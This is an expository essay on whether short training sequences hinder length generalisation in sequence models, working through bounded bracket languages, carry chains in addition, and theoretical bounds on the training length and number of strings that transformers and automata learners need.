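# Do short training sequences limit generalisation to longer ones by leaving rare compositions unseen?

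## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A sequence model is a program that learns from examples to give an answer about a string of symbols, such as words, digits or brackets. Such models often do well on strings as long as those in their training data and badly on longer ones. *Length generalisation* means correct performance on strings longer than any seen in training. One explanation for the failures is that some combinations of parts, such as brackets nested many levels deep or a carry that passes through many digits of a sum, need more room than short strings usually have. A model trained only on short strings therefore gets little or no practice with these combinations, and it makes mistakes when a long string requires them.

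Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, state this explanation most directly. They trained networks to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced and nested no deeper than a fixed limit. The training strings had 1 to 40 symbols and the test strings 41 to 500. With the limit at six levels, their own network answered 98.5% of the test strings correctly, and they attributed the errors to combinations of bracket pieces that strings of up to 40 symbols rarely contain. Brackets are convenient for this test because a simple program can compute the right answer at any length.

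Whether 98.5% counts as success depends on how strictly one defines it. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) requires zero error at every length, which no experiment can check. Experimenters instead report accuracy up to some maximum length. In both cases the long strings are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data.

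Ahuja and Mansouri distinguish length generalisation from *compositional generalisation*, which is success on new combinations of familiar symbols at the same length. In their example, a model learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. The training pairs fill a diamond inside the unit square, so each number takes every value from 0 to 1, but the corners, where both numbers are extreme, never occur. Getting the corners right is compositional generalisation, while multiplying three or four numbers correctly is length generalisation. The two are linked in the claim about short training sequences, which is that models fail on long strings because those strings contain new combinations.

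### Automata, classes and a small bracket language

Testing the claim requires an exact meaning for "combination", which automata theory provides. A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and changes state by fixed rules. Each rule, called a *transition*, gives a next state for a particular current state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in a designated state. Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, call an automaton complete when it has at least one transition for every pair of state and symbol, and deterministic when it has at most one.

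The language D_2 consists of the balanced strings of one kind of bracket nested at most two deep. With 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, 01, 0011 and 001011 belong to D_2. The string 000111 does not, because it goes three deep, and neither does 0110, which closes a bracket when none is open. The smallest complete automaton for D_2 has four states. Three correspond to zero, one or two open brackets, and the fourth is a rejecting state that the automaton enters after a violation and never leaves. The automaton starts in the state for zero open brackets and accepts a string if it ends in that state.

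A string of any length defines a function that maps each state this automaton can start in to the state it ends in after reading the string. The table gives this function for four strings.

| String | Start: none open | Start: one open | Start: two open | Start: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one open | two open | rejected | rejected |
| 1 | rejected | none open | one open | rejected |
| 01 | none open | one open | rejected | rejected |
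| 0011 | none open | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Two strings belong to the same *equivalence class* if they have the same row. The string 0101 has the same row as 01, and 010 has the same row as 0, so for this automaton the strings in each pair are interchangeable wherever they occur. The strings 01 and 0011 are both in D_2 but have different rows. Putting 01 inside another pair of brackets gives 0011, which is allowed, while putting 0011 inside another pair gives 000111, which is too deep. Evaluating a long string piece by piece therefore requires remembering more about each piece than whether it is balanced.

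D_2 has 15 classes. The class of a piece of string depends on how far it drops below its starting depth, how far it climbs above that depth, and its net change in depth. If the drop and climb add up to more than two levels, the piece leads to rejection from every starting state. The drop and climb total zero in one class (the empty string), one level in four classes, and two levels in nine. The strings that always lead to rejection form the fifteenth class.

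A language's *syntactic monoid* consists of the classes of its smallest automaton and the table that gives the result of joining any two of them. Holzer and König build it in the same way in *On Deterministic Finite Automata and Syntactic Monoid Size*, from the functions that words induce on the states. A *composition* is one use of the table to combine the results of two adjacent pieces into the result for the joined piece.

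For example, joining 0011 and 01 gives 001101. If the automaton starts with no bracket open, 0011 returns it to that state, and so does 01. From any other start, 0011 already leads to rejection, and 01 doesn't change that. So 001101 has the same row as 0011, and the entry for "0011 followed by 01" is the class of 0011. Joining 0011 to another 0011 also gives this class.

That last composition is easy to work out, but it appears only in strings of at least eight symbols. Any string with the same row as 0011 has to climb two levels and come back down, which takes at least four symbols, so putting one next to 0011 takes at least eight. A model trained only on strings of up to seven symbols would never see this composition, however many strings it saw.

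### What counts as a case depends on how the model computes

*Coverage* means which of the cases a task can require occur in the training data, and how often. Authors count different units. Valvoda and colleagues define transition coverage as the share of training samples whose path through the automaton crosses a given transition. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), the units are modules, the functions a model has to apply, and the cases of interest are those where a module never appears at some position or appears less often. For bracket strings, the natural unit depends on what the model does with them.

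For D_2, a model that reads the string symbol by symbol and tracks the current state, as the automaton does, has to know 4 × 2 = 8 transitions. All eight occur in strings of at most three symbols. A model could instead cut the string into pieces, work out a result for each and merge neighbouring results. It may then need any entry of the monoid's table, up to 15 × 15 = 225 pairs, and some of those pairs first appear in strings of eight symbols.

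The gap between the number of transitions and the number of pairs widens quickly with depth. D_6, the language on which Pert and colleagues' network scored 98.5%, has 8 states and 16 transitions, but 141 classes and therefore 19,881 pairs. Holzer and König proved that with three or more symbols, an automaton with *n* states can have a syntactic monoid of *n* to the power *n* elements. An automaton with four states and three symbols has 12 transitions, but up to 256 classes and 65,536 pairs.

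Both counts are idealisations, since a neural network holds vectors of numbers, not labelled states or classes. They are also upper limits. Pert and colleagues' network merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, then merges the results in pairs until one remains. When a round has an odd number of pieces, the network pads the last one and skips the merge, so it never has to learn the 29 pairs in which one side is the empty string. After the first round, every left-hand piece has an even number of symbols, so the class of 001, whose strings all have odd length, can never be on the left. For D_2, these restrictions leave 116 pairs that can occur.

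How a model divides a string also affects which compositions should be counted. The string 0100110011 contains 0011 followed by 0011, starting at its third symbol. Pert and colleagues' network never merges those two blocks, because it divides the string from the first symbol into 0100, 1100 and a remainder, 11. For this network, a substring search would wrongly count the string as covering the composition.

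*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) tests which methods transformers, the network design behind most current language models, learn for a task in which they read a series of rearrangements of a few objects and report the final order. The researchers overwrote internal activations for longer and longer stretches of the input and checked at which layers this changed the answer. If a model applied one rearrangement per layer, the stretch of input it had combined would grow by one position with each layer. In the trained models it grew exponentially with depth, as one would expect if they merge adjacent groups of rearrangements. Some models did this directly, while others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd and then merged groups to work out the rest. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They also report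 that chance largely decided which of the two methods a model learned, so two models with the same training data can need different things from it.

That is one family of tasks, and transformers may well compute differently on brackets or sums. Rearrangements also differ from brackets because short strings can include every composition. If all 120 orderings of five objects are available as input symbols, a model that reads symbol by symbol has 120 × 120 = 14,400 transitions to learn, a model that merges pairs has the same 14,400 pairs to learn, and each of them occurs in some two-symbol string. Short strings leave compositions unseen when some classes take many symbols to reach, as deep nesting does.

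### Compositions that cannot occur and compositions that hardly occur

The strong version of the claim is that some necessary compositions cannot occur in short training strings at all. The weak version is that they can occur, but too rarely for the model to learn them. The strong version concerns the *support* of the training distribution, which is the set of cases it can produce, and the weak version concerns *frequency*, which is how often it produces each case. For example, composing 0011 with itself takes eight symbols, so it is outside the support of every distribution over strings of up to seven symbols. A distribution that includes strings of eight symbols can produce it, with a frequency that depends on how the experimenter samples.

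Whether the strong or the weak claim applies depends on the language, the training length limit and the model. In D_n, the language with a limit of *n* levels, the pair that needs the longest string is *n* opening brackets followed by *n* closing ones, next to a copy of itself. This takes 4*n* symbols. For D_6 that is 24, within a training limit of 40, so only the weak claim could explain errors on D_6. For D_12 it is 48, so a model that merges pairs cannot encounter this pair in training strings of 40 symbols. But all 28 transitions of D_12 fit into strings of 13 symbols. For D_12, with the same training data, the strong claim is therefore true of a model that merges pairs but false of one that reads symbol by symbol.

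A composition inside the support can still be missing from a particular training set. If it occurs in a random training string with probability *p*, a set of *N* strings contains *Np* examples of it on average, and contains none with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *N*, or roughly e to the power −*Np*. If *p* is one in a million and *N* is 100,000, the set has about a 90% chance of containing no examples. The weak claim covers both this case and the case where the set contains a few examples, but too few to learn from.

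If the weak claim is right, it should help to train on more short strings, or on the same number with the rare compositions made more common. If the strong claim is right, no number of short strings will supply what is missing. Theorists can isolate the strong claim by assuming unlimited data, as Ahuja and Mansouri do, because every case inside the support then appears as often as needed.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, make a similar distinction between two things an experimenter controls, the length and the number of training strings. Length determines which behaviours are observable, and below a task-dependent threshold the data cannot distinguish the right rule from some wrong one. The number of strings determines how reliably the model learns the observable behaviours. This distinction is close to the one between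 support and frequency but does not match it exactly, because longer strings also make informative events more common, as Henry and colleagues point out. Increasing training length therefore changes both support and frequency.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the explanation runs as follows.

1. Long test strings require certain compositions.
2. Short training strings lack those compositions, or contain them very rarely.
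3. The model does not work out the missing compositions from the ones it has seen.
4. Therefore the model makes mistakes on long strings.

A longer test string does not necessarily require compositions unseen in training. For example, a string of 500 symbols that repeats 01 never nests deeper than one level. The compositions a test requires depend on how the experimenter samples the long strings and how the model splits them. Probability calculations for a given sampling method and direct counts over the test strings can both help test the premise that longer strings require new compositions.

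The same two tools can be applied to the training data. In formal languages and arithmetic, this is the easiest premise to check, because a program can compute the class of every piece of every training string and count the pairs. The result holds only for the way of merging that the program assumes.

Most of the disagreement ought to be about whether the model can infer the results of joins it has not seen. Joining pieces is associative, so joining *a* and *b* and then adding *c* gives the same result as joining *a* to the combined *bc*. A model whose merging rule respected this exactly would need only the results of adding a single symbol to each class. For D_2 that is 15 × 2 = 30 entries, which are all available in strings of at most five symbols and determine the other 195. For D_12 the corresponding entries are available in strings of at most 25 symbols. So even where the strong claim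 holds, the training data may contain enough information to settle the missing pairs, and the question is whether the model uses it. Pert and colleagues designed their network to favour associativity but not to enforce it exactly.

Proofs about training length and sample size can show that two rules agree on every training string below some length, so that the data don't favour the right one, but they cannot show that a trained model will learn the wrong one, because that depends on the biases of the architecture and training procedure. In apparent counterexamples, where a model succeeds on long strings after seeing few of the compositions they contain, the model must have generalised to the unseen ones.

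The claim is causal, but a model can fail on long strings for other reasons. Pert and colleagues mention two. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry an internal state forward, put early symbols through many more steps than late ones, and transformers apply a fixed number of layers however long the string is. Either could produce errors even when the training data contains every composition. Training on longer strings cannot separate these causes from unseen compositions, because it improves coverage and also gives the model practice at length. A better experiment varies how often the rare compositions occur and keeps the training length fixed. If the claim is right, accuracy on long strings should rise as the rare compositions become more frequent, and the remaining errors should fall mainly on strings that contain compositions the model has not seen.

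## How rare long carries and deep nesting are in short sequences

The second premise is that short training strings contain certain compositions very rarely or not at all. For addition and brackets, we can calculate the probabilities by hand or with a few lines of code. The simplest starting point is to treat every example of a given length as equally likely.

### Carries in random sums

When two numbers of *n* random digits each are added from right to left, the two digits at each position form one of 100 equally likely pairs. In 45 pairs the digits sum to 10 or more, so the position produces a carry whether or not one arrives from the right. In 10 pairs they sum to exactly 9, so the position produces a carry only if one arrives. In the remaining 45 they sum to 8 or less, so an arriving carry stops there.

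A *carry chain* is a run of adjacent positions through which one carry passes. For a chain to start at the last digit and run through all *n* positions, the last pair must start a carry and each of the other *n* − 1 pairs must sum to 9. The probability of this is

0.45 × 0.1^(*n* − 1).

In a sum of two random three-digit numbers, the probability of a full carry chain, which starts in the units and passes through every digit, is 0.0045, or about one sum in 222. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example 381 + 619 = 1000, where 1 + 9 starts the carry, and 8 + 1 and 3 + 6 pass it on. Each extra digit makes a full chain ten times rarer, so for ten digits the probability is 4.5 in ten billion. A training set of 30 million three-digit sums would contain about 135,000 full chains. A set of 30 million ten-digit sums would contain 0.0135 on average,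 so it would have about a 1.3% chance of containing even one.

Shorter chains are more common, partly because they can start at more positions. A chain of at least *k* positions can start at *n* − *k* + 1 places in an *n*-digit sum. In a random ten-digit sum, a chain of three or more positions can start at eight places, with probability 0.0045 at each, so the sum contains 8 × 0.0045 = 0.036 such chains on average.

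Applied to the test data, the same formula casts doubt on the first premise, that long strings require compositions which short ones lack. A random 100-digit sum contains on average 0.044 chains of four or more positions, and chains of ten or more occur about four times in a hundred million such sums. Making the numbers longer hardly makes the carry chains longer, so a model could get most random 100-digit sums right without handling a chain of more than three positions. This is why Zhou and colleagues also test on sums with the longest possible chain for their length.

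### Drawing the sums differently

Experimenters rarely draw operands (the two numbers to be added) uniformly from all numbers below a large limit, because most of those numbers are long. Of all numbers with up to ten digits, 90% have exactly ten, and only one in ten million has three or fewer. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) avoids this imbalance by first drawing the number of digits and then a random number of that length.

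Drawing the length first makes full ten-position carry chains rarer, because fewer sums are long enough to contain one. If each operand's length is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, only 19% of sums have a ten-digit operand. A full chain needs only one such operand, since 9,999,999,999 + 1 carries through every position.

Zhou and colleagues use a third method, balanced carry sampling. They draw the length of the first number, draw the length of the carry chain uniformly from zero up to that length, and then choose a second number that produces such a chain. If the first number has ten digits, the probability of a full chain is 1 in 11. Since there are ten possible lengths, the probability of drawing both a ten-digit first number and a full chain is 1 in 110.

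| How the experimenter draws the sums | Ten-position chains per ten billion sums | Expected number in 30 million sums |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random digits in each operand | 4.5 | 0.0135 |
| Length of each operand first, from 1 to 10 | about 0.9 | about 0.003 |
| Length first, then length of the chain | about 91 million | about 273,000 |

All three data sets have a maximum training length of ten digits, but the last has nearly 100 million times as many full chains as the second.

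*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) uses an initial training set for addition of 2 million sums with operands of 1 to 16 digits, drawing the lengths first. By the formula above, such a set should contain three or four carry chains of seven or more positions and probably none of eight or more. So although the set includes 16-digit sums, its longest carry chain probably covers fewer than half of the 16 positions.

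### Depth in random bracket strings

For brackets, the corresponding question is how many balanced strings of a given length reach a given depth. A small recurrence answers it. Let *N*(*x*, *y*) be the number of ways to be *y* levels deep after *x* symbols without ever closing a bracket that is not open or going deeper than a chosen limit. The last symbol either opened a bracket from depth *y* − 1 or closed one from depth *y* + 1, so

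*N*(*x*, *y*) = *N*(*x* − 1, *y* − 1) + *N*(*x* − 1, *y* + 1).

The count starts from the empty string, with *N*(0, 0) = 1, and *N* is zero at any depth below zero or above the limit. The table below shows the recurrence's counts for strings of up to six symbols, with a limit of two levels.

| Symbols read | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
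| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Of the five balanced strings of six symbols, one stays within one level of nesting and four stay within two. Subtracting gives one string of depth exactly one, three of depth two and one of depth three. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists these counts, and those for longer strings, in entry *A080936*.

There are 6,564,120,420 balanced strings of 40 symbols. Of these, 4,738,962,369 (72%) nest at least six deep, 1,810,919,488 (28%) at least eight deep, and 43,455,945 (0.66%) at least twelve deep. These figures match an exact formula that Dershowitz and Rinderknecht derive by elementary counting in *The Average Height of Catalan Trees by Counting Lattice Paths*. For a depth of at least twelve, the formula reduces to three binomial coefficients, the numbers of ways to choose 8, 7 and 6 items from 40: 76,904,685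 − 2 × 18,643,560 + 3,838,380 = 43,455,945.

The formula comes from *The Average Height of Planted Plane Trees* (1972), by N. G. de Bruijn, Donald Knuth and S. O. Rice. A balanced string of *m* bracket pairs corresponds to a tree with *m* edges, whose height, counted in nodes, is one more than the depth of the string. They proved that the average height approaches √(π*m*) as *m* grows. For 40 symbols, or 20 pairs, this gives a height of 7.9 and so a depth of about 6.9. The exact average is 6.6, found by dividing the total depth of all such strings (OEIS *A136439*) by their number. For 500 symbols the approximation gives a depth of about 27, so a string 12.5 times as long is on average only about four times as deep.

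At 500 symbols, 99.995% of balanced strings reach depth twelve, against 0.66% at 40 symbols. That comparison is misleading for D_12, because nearly all balanced strings of 500 symbols are too deep to belong to it. It is fairer to sample uniformly from strings of depth at most twelve and measure the share that reach twelve.

| Limit | All balanced strings of 40 symbols at least this deep | 40-symbol strings within the limit that reach it | 500-symbol strings within the limit that reach it |
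|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72% | 46% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 28% | 16% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 0.66% | 0.49% | 84% |

Deep nesting is very rare in short strings only for the depth limit of twelve. Nearly half of the 40-symbol strings in D_6 reach six levels, so a lack of deep strings as such cannot explain the errors that Pert and colleagues' network makes on that language.

A particular composition can be rare even when deep nesting is common. When that network reads a string of 32 symbols, its last merge joins the first 16 symbols to the last 16. Of the 1,430 balanced strings of 16 symbols, 75 are exactly six deep, so in 75 × 75 = 5,625 strings the last merge joins two balanced halves that both reach the depth limit. Of all the pairs the network must join in D_6, this one needs the longest string to appear. D_6 contains 24,979,584 strings of 32 symbols, so about one in 4,400 strings drawn uniformly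 from them includes this merge.

Even so, one in 4,400 may be enough. Pert and colleagues trained on 256 million D_6 strings, in a million steps of 256 strings each. If half of those were valid and one in forty had 32 symbols, a uniform generator would have produced the merge about 700 times at that length alone. Whether 700 examples are enough depends on how the network learns, which we can't determine by counting examples.

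### How bracket generators change the odds

Pert and colleagues drew the lengths of the training strings in that experiment uniformly from 1 to 40, and a string needs at least 24 symbols to reach depth twelve. The share of D_12 strings that reach this depth is 0.49% at length 40, but about 0.06% when averaged over the even lengths from 2 to 40.

They also built the valid strings differently, by adapting D. B. Arnold and M. R. Sleep's algorithm for drawing balanced strings uniformly so that it respected the depth limit. For the training lengths only, they then added random noise to the probability of closing a bracket and lowered that probability as the string got deeper, by up to 0.1 at the limit. In a uniform draw of 40 symbols, about 1 string in 3,400 begins with twelve opening brackets in a row, compared with about 1 in 1,000 under the bias for D_12, calculated without the noise.

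The invalid strings give a model that reads from left to right little practice with depth. Pert and colleagues generated them as random sequences of opening and closing brackets. Half of such sequences break a rule immediately by starting with a closing bracket, and about three quarters have broken one by the tenth symbol. Once a sequence has broken a rule, its depth no longer matters.

The test strings of 41 to 500 symbols came from the generator without noise or bias, so they differed from the training strings in more than length. For the same maximum length, the choice of generator can change how often a case occurs by a factor of three, as with the bias toward depth, or by a factor of 100 million, as with the carry chains. Two results with the same training length are therefore comparable only if the generators are also similar.

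### Rare cases that a model may not need

A long carry chain can be extremely rare even when every step needed to compute it is common. A model that adds from right to left and tracks the carry has 2 × 100 = 200 transitions to learn, one for each combination of a carry (present or absent) and a digit pair. All 200 occur in two-digit sums. The rarest are those with an incoming carry, and each of these occurs in 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045 of random two-digit sums, or about 135,000 times in 30 million.

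Two-digit sums also contain every way of joining two blocks of digit pairs. Any block produces a carry, blocks one, or passes on whatever arrives, so there are nine combinations. The rarest, in which both blocks pass a carry on, occurs in 1% of two-digit sums. A model that had learned these nine combinations exactly could follow a carry through any number of digits without having seen a long chain.

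Other rules can be learned, or at least ruled out, only from examples with long carry chains. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model which writes its answer from the most significant digit has to work out the carry through all the digits before it writes the first one. Such a model could instead look only three positions to the right of each digit and assume no carry if all three pairs sum to 9. This shortcut goes wrong only when a chain covers four or more positions, which happens in about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums. Training would seldom penalise the shortcut, but it would fail on every sum with a full chain. A model that tracks the carry step by step is not harmed by the rarity of long chains.

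## Proofs about how long and how many training sequences are needed

A shortcut that looks only three digits to the right can survive training because long carry chains are rare. Other wrong rules survive because no string within the training length contradicts them. For example, the languages D_12 and D_13 differ only on strings that reach depth 13, and the shortest such balanced string has 26 symbols. If training strings have at most 25 symbols, D_12 and D_13 give every one of them the same label, however many strings the training set contains. A *length threshold* is the training length below which some wrong rule fits all possible data in this way. Theorists have calculated thresholds for several kinds of model, and some have also calculated how many strings a learner needs above the threshold.

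### Thresholds for finite automata

Chen, Ma and Li (2025) proved in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that if a language's smallest automaton has *c* states, the labelled strings of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols are enough to identify the language. Their learner tries automata in order of size and outputs the first one that labels every training string correctly.

The number comes from a standard argument. Suppose two automata have at most *c* states each, so at most 2*c* together. We sort all these states into two groups, accepting and rejecting. In each round, we then split any group in which the same symbol takes two states to different groups. If a round splits nothing, no later round will. The number of groups grows from two to at most 2*c*, so the splitting stops after at most 2*c* − 2 rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the automata agree on every string,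 so two automata that recognise different languages disagree on some string of at most 2*c* − 2 symbols. The learner never outputs an automaton larger than the right one, so if its choice fits all strings up to that length, it recognises the right language.

D_*n* has *n* + 2 states, so the sufficient length is 14 symbols for D_6 and 26 for D_12. There are only 32,767 strings of up to 14 symbols, and their labels identify D_6 completely. For D_12, this learner doesn't need to see the pair of deep blocks that first appears at 48 symbols. Neural networks don't learn by searching through automata in order of size, though, so they may not use this information.

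### Fixed-precision transformers and the longest chain

Henry and colleagues consider the length and number of strings together, for transformers. In a *fixed-precision* transformer, every weight belongs to one finite set of numbers, and the network rounds every intermediate result to a number in that set. Their transformers have no position labels and give an output at every position, and each position attends only to earlier ones.

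Rounding limits what such a network can record about the past. It can count how often something has happened only up to a limit, *r*, after which the sums overflow. Its record amounts to a finite list of yes-or-no facts, such as "an *a* has occurred" or "a *b* has occurred after an *a*". Each fact can change from no to yes but never back.

The theory compares a *teacher*, a transformer that computes the right answers, with a *student*, the network that learning produces. The student is at least as large as the teacher and gives the same answer on every training string. Henry and colleagues construct an automaton that reads a string, tracks both networks' facts, and enters a permanent disagreement state as soon as the two outputs differ. Because facts never revert, the automaton never returns to a state it has left, so at each symbol it either stays in its current state or moves to a new one.

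Suppose the teacher outputs at each position whether the string so far contains at least ten 1s, and the student always outputs no. The automaton moves to a new state at each 1 until it has seen ten, and stays in the same state at each 0. Its longest chain has ten steps, and the shortest string on which the student is wrong is ten 1s in a row.

The general proof uses the same idea. If two networks disagree on any string, there is a shortest string on which they disagree. No symbol in that string can leave the automaton in the same state, because deleting the symbol would give a shorter string with the same result. Each symbol therefore moves the automaton one step forward, so the string is no longer than the longest chain. If *C* is an upper bound on the length of that chain, two networks that agree on all strings of up to *C* symbols agree on all strings.

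Henry and colleagues calculate *C* from the sizes of the networks in two ways and use the smaller result. One is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose *s* items from *rL* + *s*, where *L* is the number of layers in the student and *s* is the number of symbols in the alphabet. With *r* = 10, five layers and two symbols, this is 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326. The other grows in proportion to depth but exponentially with the number of dimensions per attention head. They also show that any such bound must depend on both depth and precision. For example, they construct pairs of two-layer networks that first disagree at *k* + 2 symbols, using a set of about 4*k* numbers.

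The theorem doesn't cover bounded bracket languages, because an automaton for D_2 moves from no open brackets to one and back. A fixed-precision transformer cannot track such a cycle over strings of unlimited length. Carries pose the same problem, since a carry can appear, stop and appear again.

### The error bound

Suppose the training set consists of *N* strings drawn uniformly from all strings of up to *K* symbols. Henry and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the student's error rate on strings drawn the same way with any larger maximum length is at most

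*ρB* / (*N* × *a*_C(*K*)), where *a*_C(*K*) = Pr(Bin(*K*, 1/*s*) ≥ *C*).

Here Bin(*K*, 1/*s*) is the number of successes in *K* independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/*s*. *B* depends on the sizes of the networks, their precision and the desired level of confidence. *ρ* = *s*/(*s* − 1) is at most 2.

The proof first uses a conventional sample-size argument to show that a student which fits *N* random strings has an error rate of at most *B*/*N* on new strings from the training distribution. It then uses the automaton to extend this bound to longer strings. Until the outcome is settled, at least one of the *s* symbols moves the automaton forward, so a random symbol does so with probability at least 1/*s*. The outcome is settled after *C* forward steps. Therefore, at least the share *a*_C(*K*) of all the disagreement that would ever appear in an endless random string has appeared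 by symbol *K*. The factor *ρ* accounts for training strings shorter than *K*.

In the example with ten 1s, *s* = 2 and *C* = 10, and *a*_C(*K*) is exactly the probability that a random string of *K* symbols contains at least ten 1s. The table shows how this probability affects how much data the bound requires. *N*₀ is the number of strings required when *K* is very large.

| Training length *K* | *a*_C(*K*) | Strings needed | Total symbols needed |
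|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 *N*₀ | 10,240 *N*₀ |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 *N*₀ | 99 *N*₀ |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 *N*₀ | 34 *N*₀ |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1.1 *N*₀ | 28 *N*₀ |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1.02 *N*₀ | 31 *N*₀ |

This formula covers both versions of the claim about short training sequences. Below *C* symbols, no string can be informative, so increasing *N* does not help. Just above *C*, informative strings are possible but rare, and adding five symbols to each string reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 150. From about *sC* symbols onwards, most strings are already informative, so making them longer helps little, and reducing the error further requires more strings.

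These regimes suggest how to use a fixed number of training symbols. Setting *K* = *sC* always brings the bound within a factor of two of its best possible value. In the example, this rule gives 20 symbols and a bound of 34 *N*₀, while the best choice is 25 symbols, with a bound of 28 *N*₀. Henry and colleagues also give a more elaborate formula that approaches the best choice as *C* grows. For *C* = 10, it recommends 39 symbols, and the resulting bound of 39 *N*₀ is worse than the simple rule's.

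An upper bound on error can't show that a learner with less data will fail, so Henry and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for some task families. In these tasks, the first symbol may select one of *d* branches, and *C* further symbols of a certain kind must follow before the correct output depends on a hidden yes-or-no value for that branch. The values are independent, so a learner without an example from the end of a branch can only guess that branch's value. For a suitably chosen input distribution, *N* × *a*_C(*K*) must be at least *d*/(8*ε*) to bring the average error on very long strings down to *ε*. If the informative strings become half as common, the required *N* doubles.

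This lower bound is for tasks where nothing connects the missing cases to the others. It therefore supports the weak claim for tasks that resemble a list of unrelated facts. It doesn't settle the question for brackets, because associativity links their compositions.

### What Henry and colleagues' experiments add

Henry and colleagues tested the predictions on three families of tasks, using transformers with ordinary 32-bit numbers and gradient-based training. In the *alternating* task, the network decides whether a string of *a*s and *b*s starts with *a* and contains at least *k* blocks of equal letters. In the *alphabet* task, it decides whether all *k* letters of an alphabet have occurred. In the *induction-head* task, it lists, at each position, which letters have followed the current letter earlier in the string. A test string counted as correct only if every output in it was correct.

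The experiments used one task from each family: six alternating blocks, an alphabet of 15 letters, and induction over seven letters. They varied the number and length of the training strings, tested on 2,000 strings five times as long as those in training, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. The settings that reached 75% accuracy with the fewest training symbols typically used fewer, longer strings. Longer strings kept their advantage when the total number of training symbols was held constant.

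In the alphabet task, longer training strings help because they are more likely to contain all 15 letters. No string of 14 letters can, while about 80% of random strings of 62 letters do. Practice on long strings may also account for part of the gain, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of coverage. The networks had no position labels, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain the failures after training on short strings.

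Henry and colleagues kept only runs that reached perfect accuracy on the training set. This matches the theorem's assumption that the student fits its data, but a reported accuracy may come from only one seed out of ten, and settings where no run succeeded have no result. If ordinary training fits long strings less reliably, ignoring failed runs makes training on long strings look better than it is.

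Henry and colleagues also compared tasks of different sizes within each family, such as alphabets of 10, 12, 15 and 20 letters. Larger tasks generally needed longer strings and more of them. When varying the number of strings, they chose each task's training length so that about 80% of strings contained the required blocks or letters or, in the induction-head task, 50% contained all the required letter pairs. Larger tasks still tended to need more examples, so the number needed doesn't depend only on the share of fully informative strings. But in the alphabet and induction-head tasks, a larger *k* also changes the alphabet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's size.

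### Transformers that can count further

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate thresholds for transformers without such strict rounding. They study *limit transformers*, idealised networks that accept inputs of any length and whose position information repeats with a fixed period or depends on a limited number of recent symbols. Their theorems give a length *N* such that if the outputs of two of these networks differ by at most *ε* on all strings up to length *N*, the difference stays of order *ε* on every longer string.

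For one layer, *N* grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size and with 1/*ε*², so doubling the vocabulary multiplies this part of the bound by 64, and halving the permitted error *ε* multiplies it by 4. *N* must also be large enough for rounding to turn attention into an equal average over the highest-scoring positions. For two layers, Izzo and colleagues assume exact arithmetic instead, and their bound grows exponentially with the size of some of the first-layer weights.

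The proofs replace a long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both networks. For one layer, it is enough to preserve the proportions of the symbols that receive attention. A short string can do this, but it can't reproduce a feature such as twelve levels of nesting. Izzo and colleagues tested the idea on tasks that suit it, such as computing a function of the proportions of 0s and 1s. As test strings became longer, the error levelled off, at a lower value when the training strings were longer.

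Brackets need a richer class of programs, written in *C-RASP*, a small formal language whose programs count the symbols read so far and compare the counts. Theorists expect transformers to generalise in length on the tasks C-RASP can describe. A C-RASP program for D_4 checks that opening brackets outnumber closing ones by between zero and four at every position, and that the two counts are equal at the end. Chen and colleagues proved that strings of length proportional to *T*² are enough for programs with one layer of counting, where *T* measures the size of the program's constants. For a restricted class with two layers, the sufficient length grows as *T* to a power proportional to the number of attention heads.

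Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, showed that this restricted two-layer class cannot express bounded bracket languages, because its programs lack constant terms such as the 4 in D_4. They proved that no computable formula can give a length threshold from program size for two-layer C-RASP programs without this restriction. The same holds for transformers that round everywhere except inside attention.

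In their proof, Yang and colleagues turn any system of equations in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the system. To check *x* × *y* = *z*, the program requires a run of *x*s at the start and then one equally long block of *z*s for each *y*. If a formula gave the length threshold, one could find out whether the equations have a solution by running the program on every string up to that length. If it accepted none, it would be indistinguishable from a program that rejects everything, so the equations would have no solution. This method would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved no algorithm can solve.

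A particular task can still have a threshold under this result. There are only finitely many programs of any given size, so some finite length distinguishes all those that differ. But no algorithm can calculate that length for every size, and it grows with size faster than any computable function. The hard cases in the proof are programs built to encode equations, and the proof gives no reason to expect a similar difficulty with D_6.

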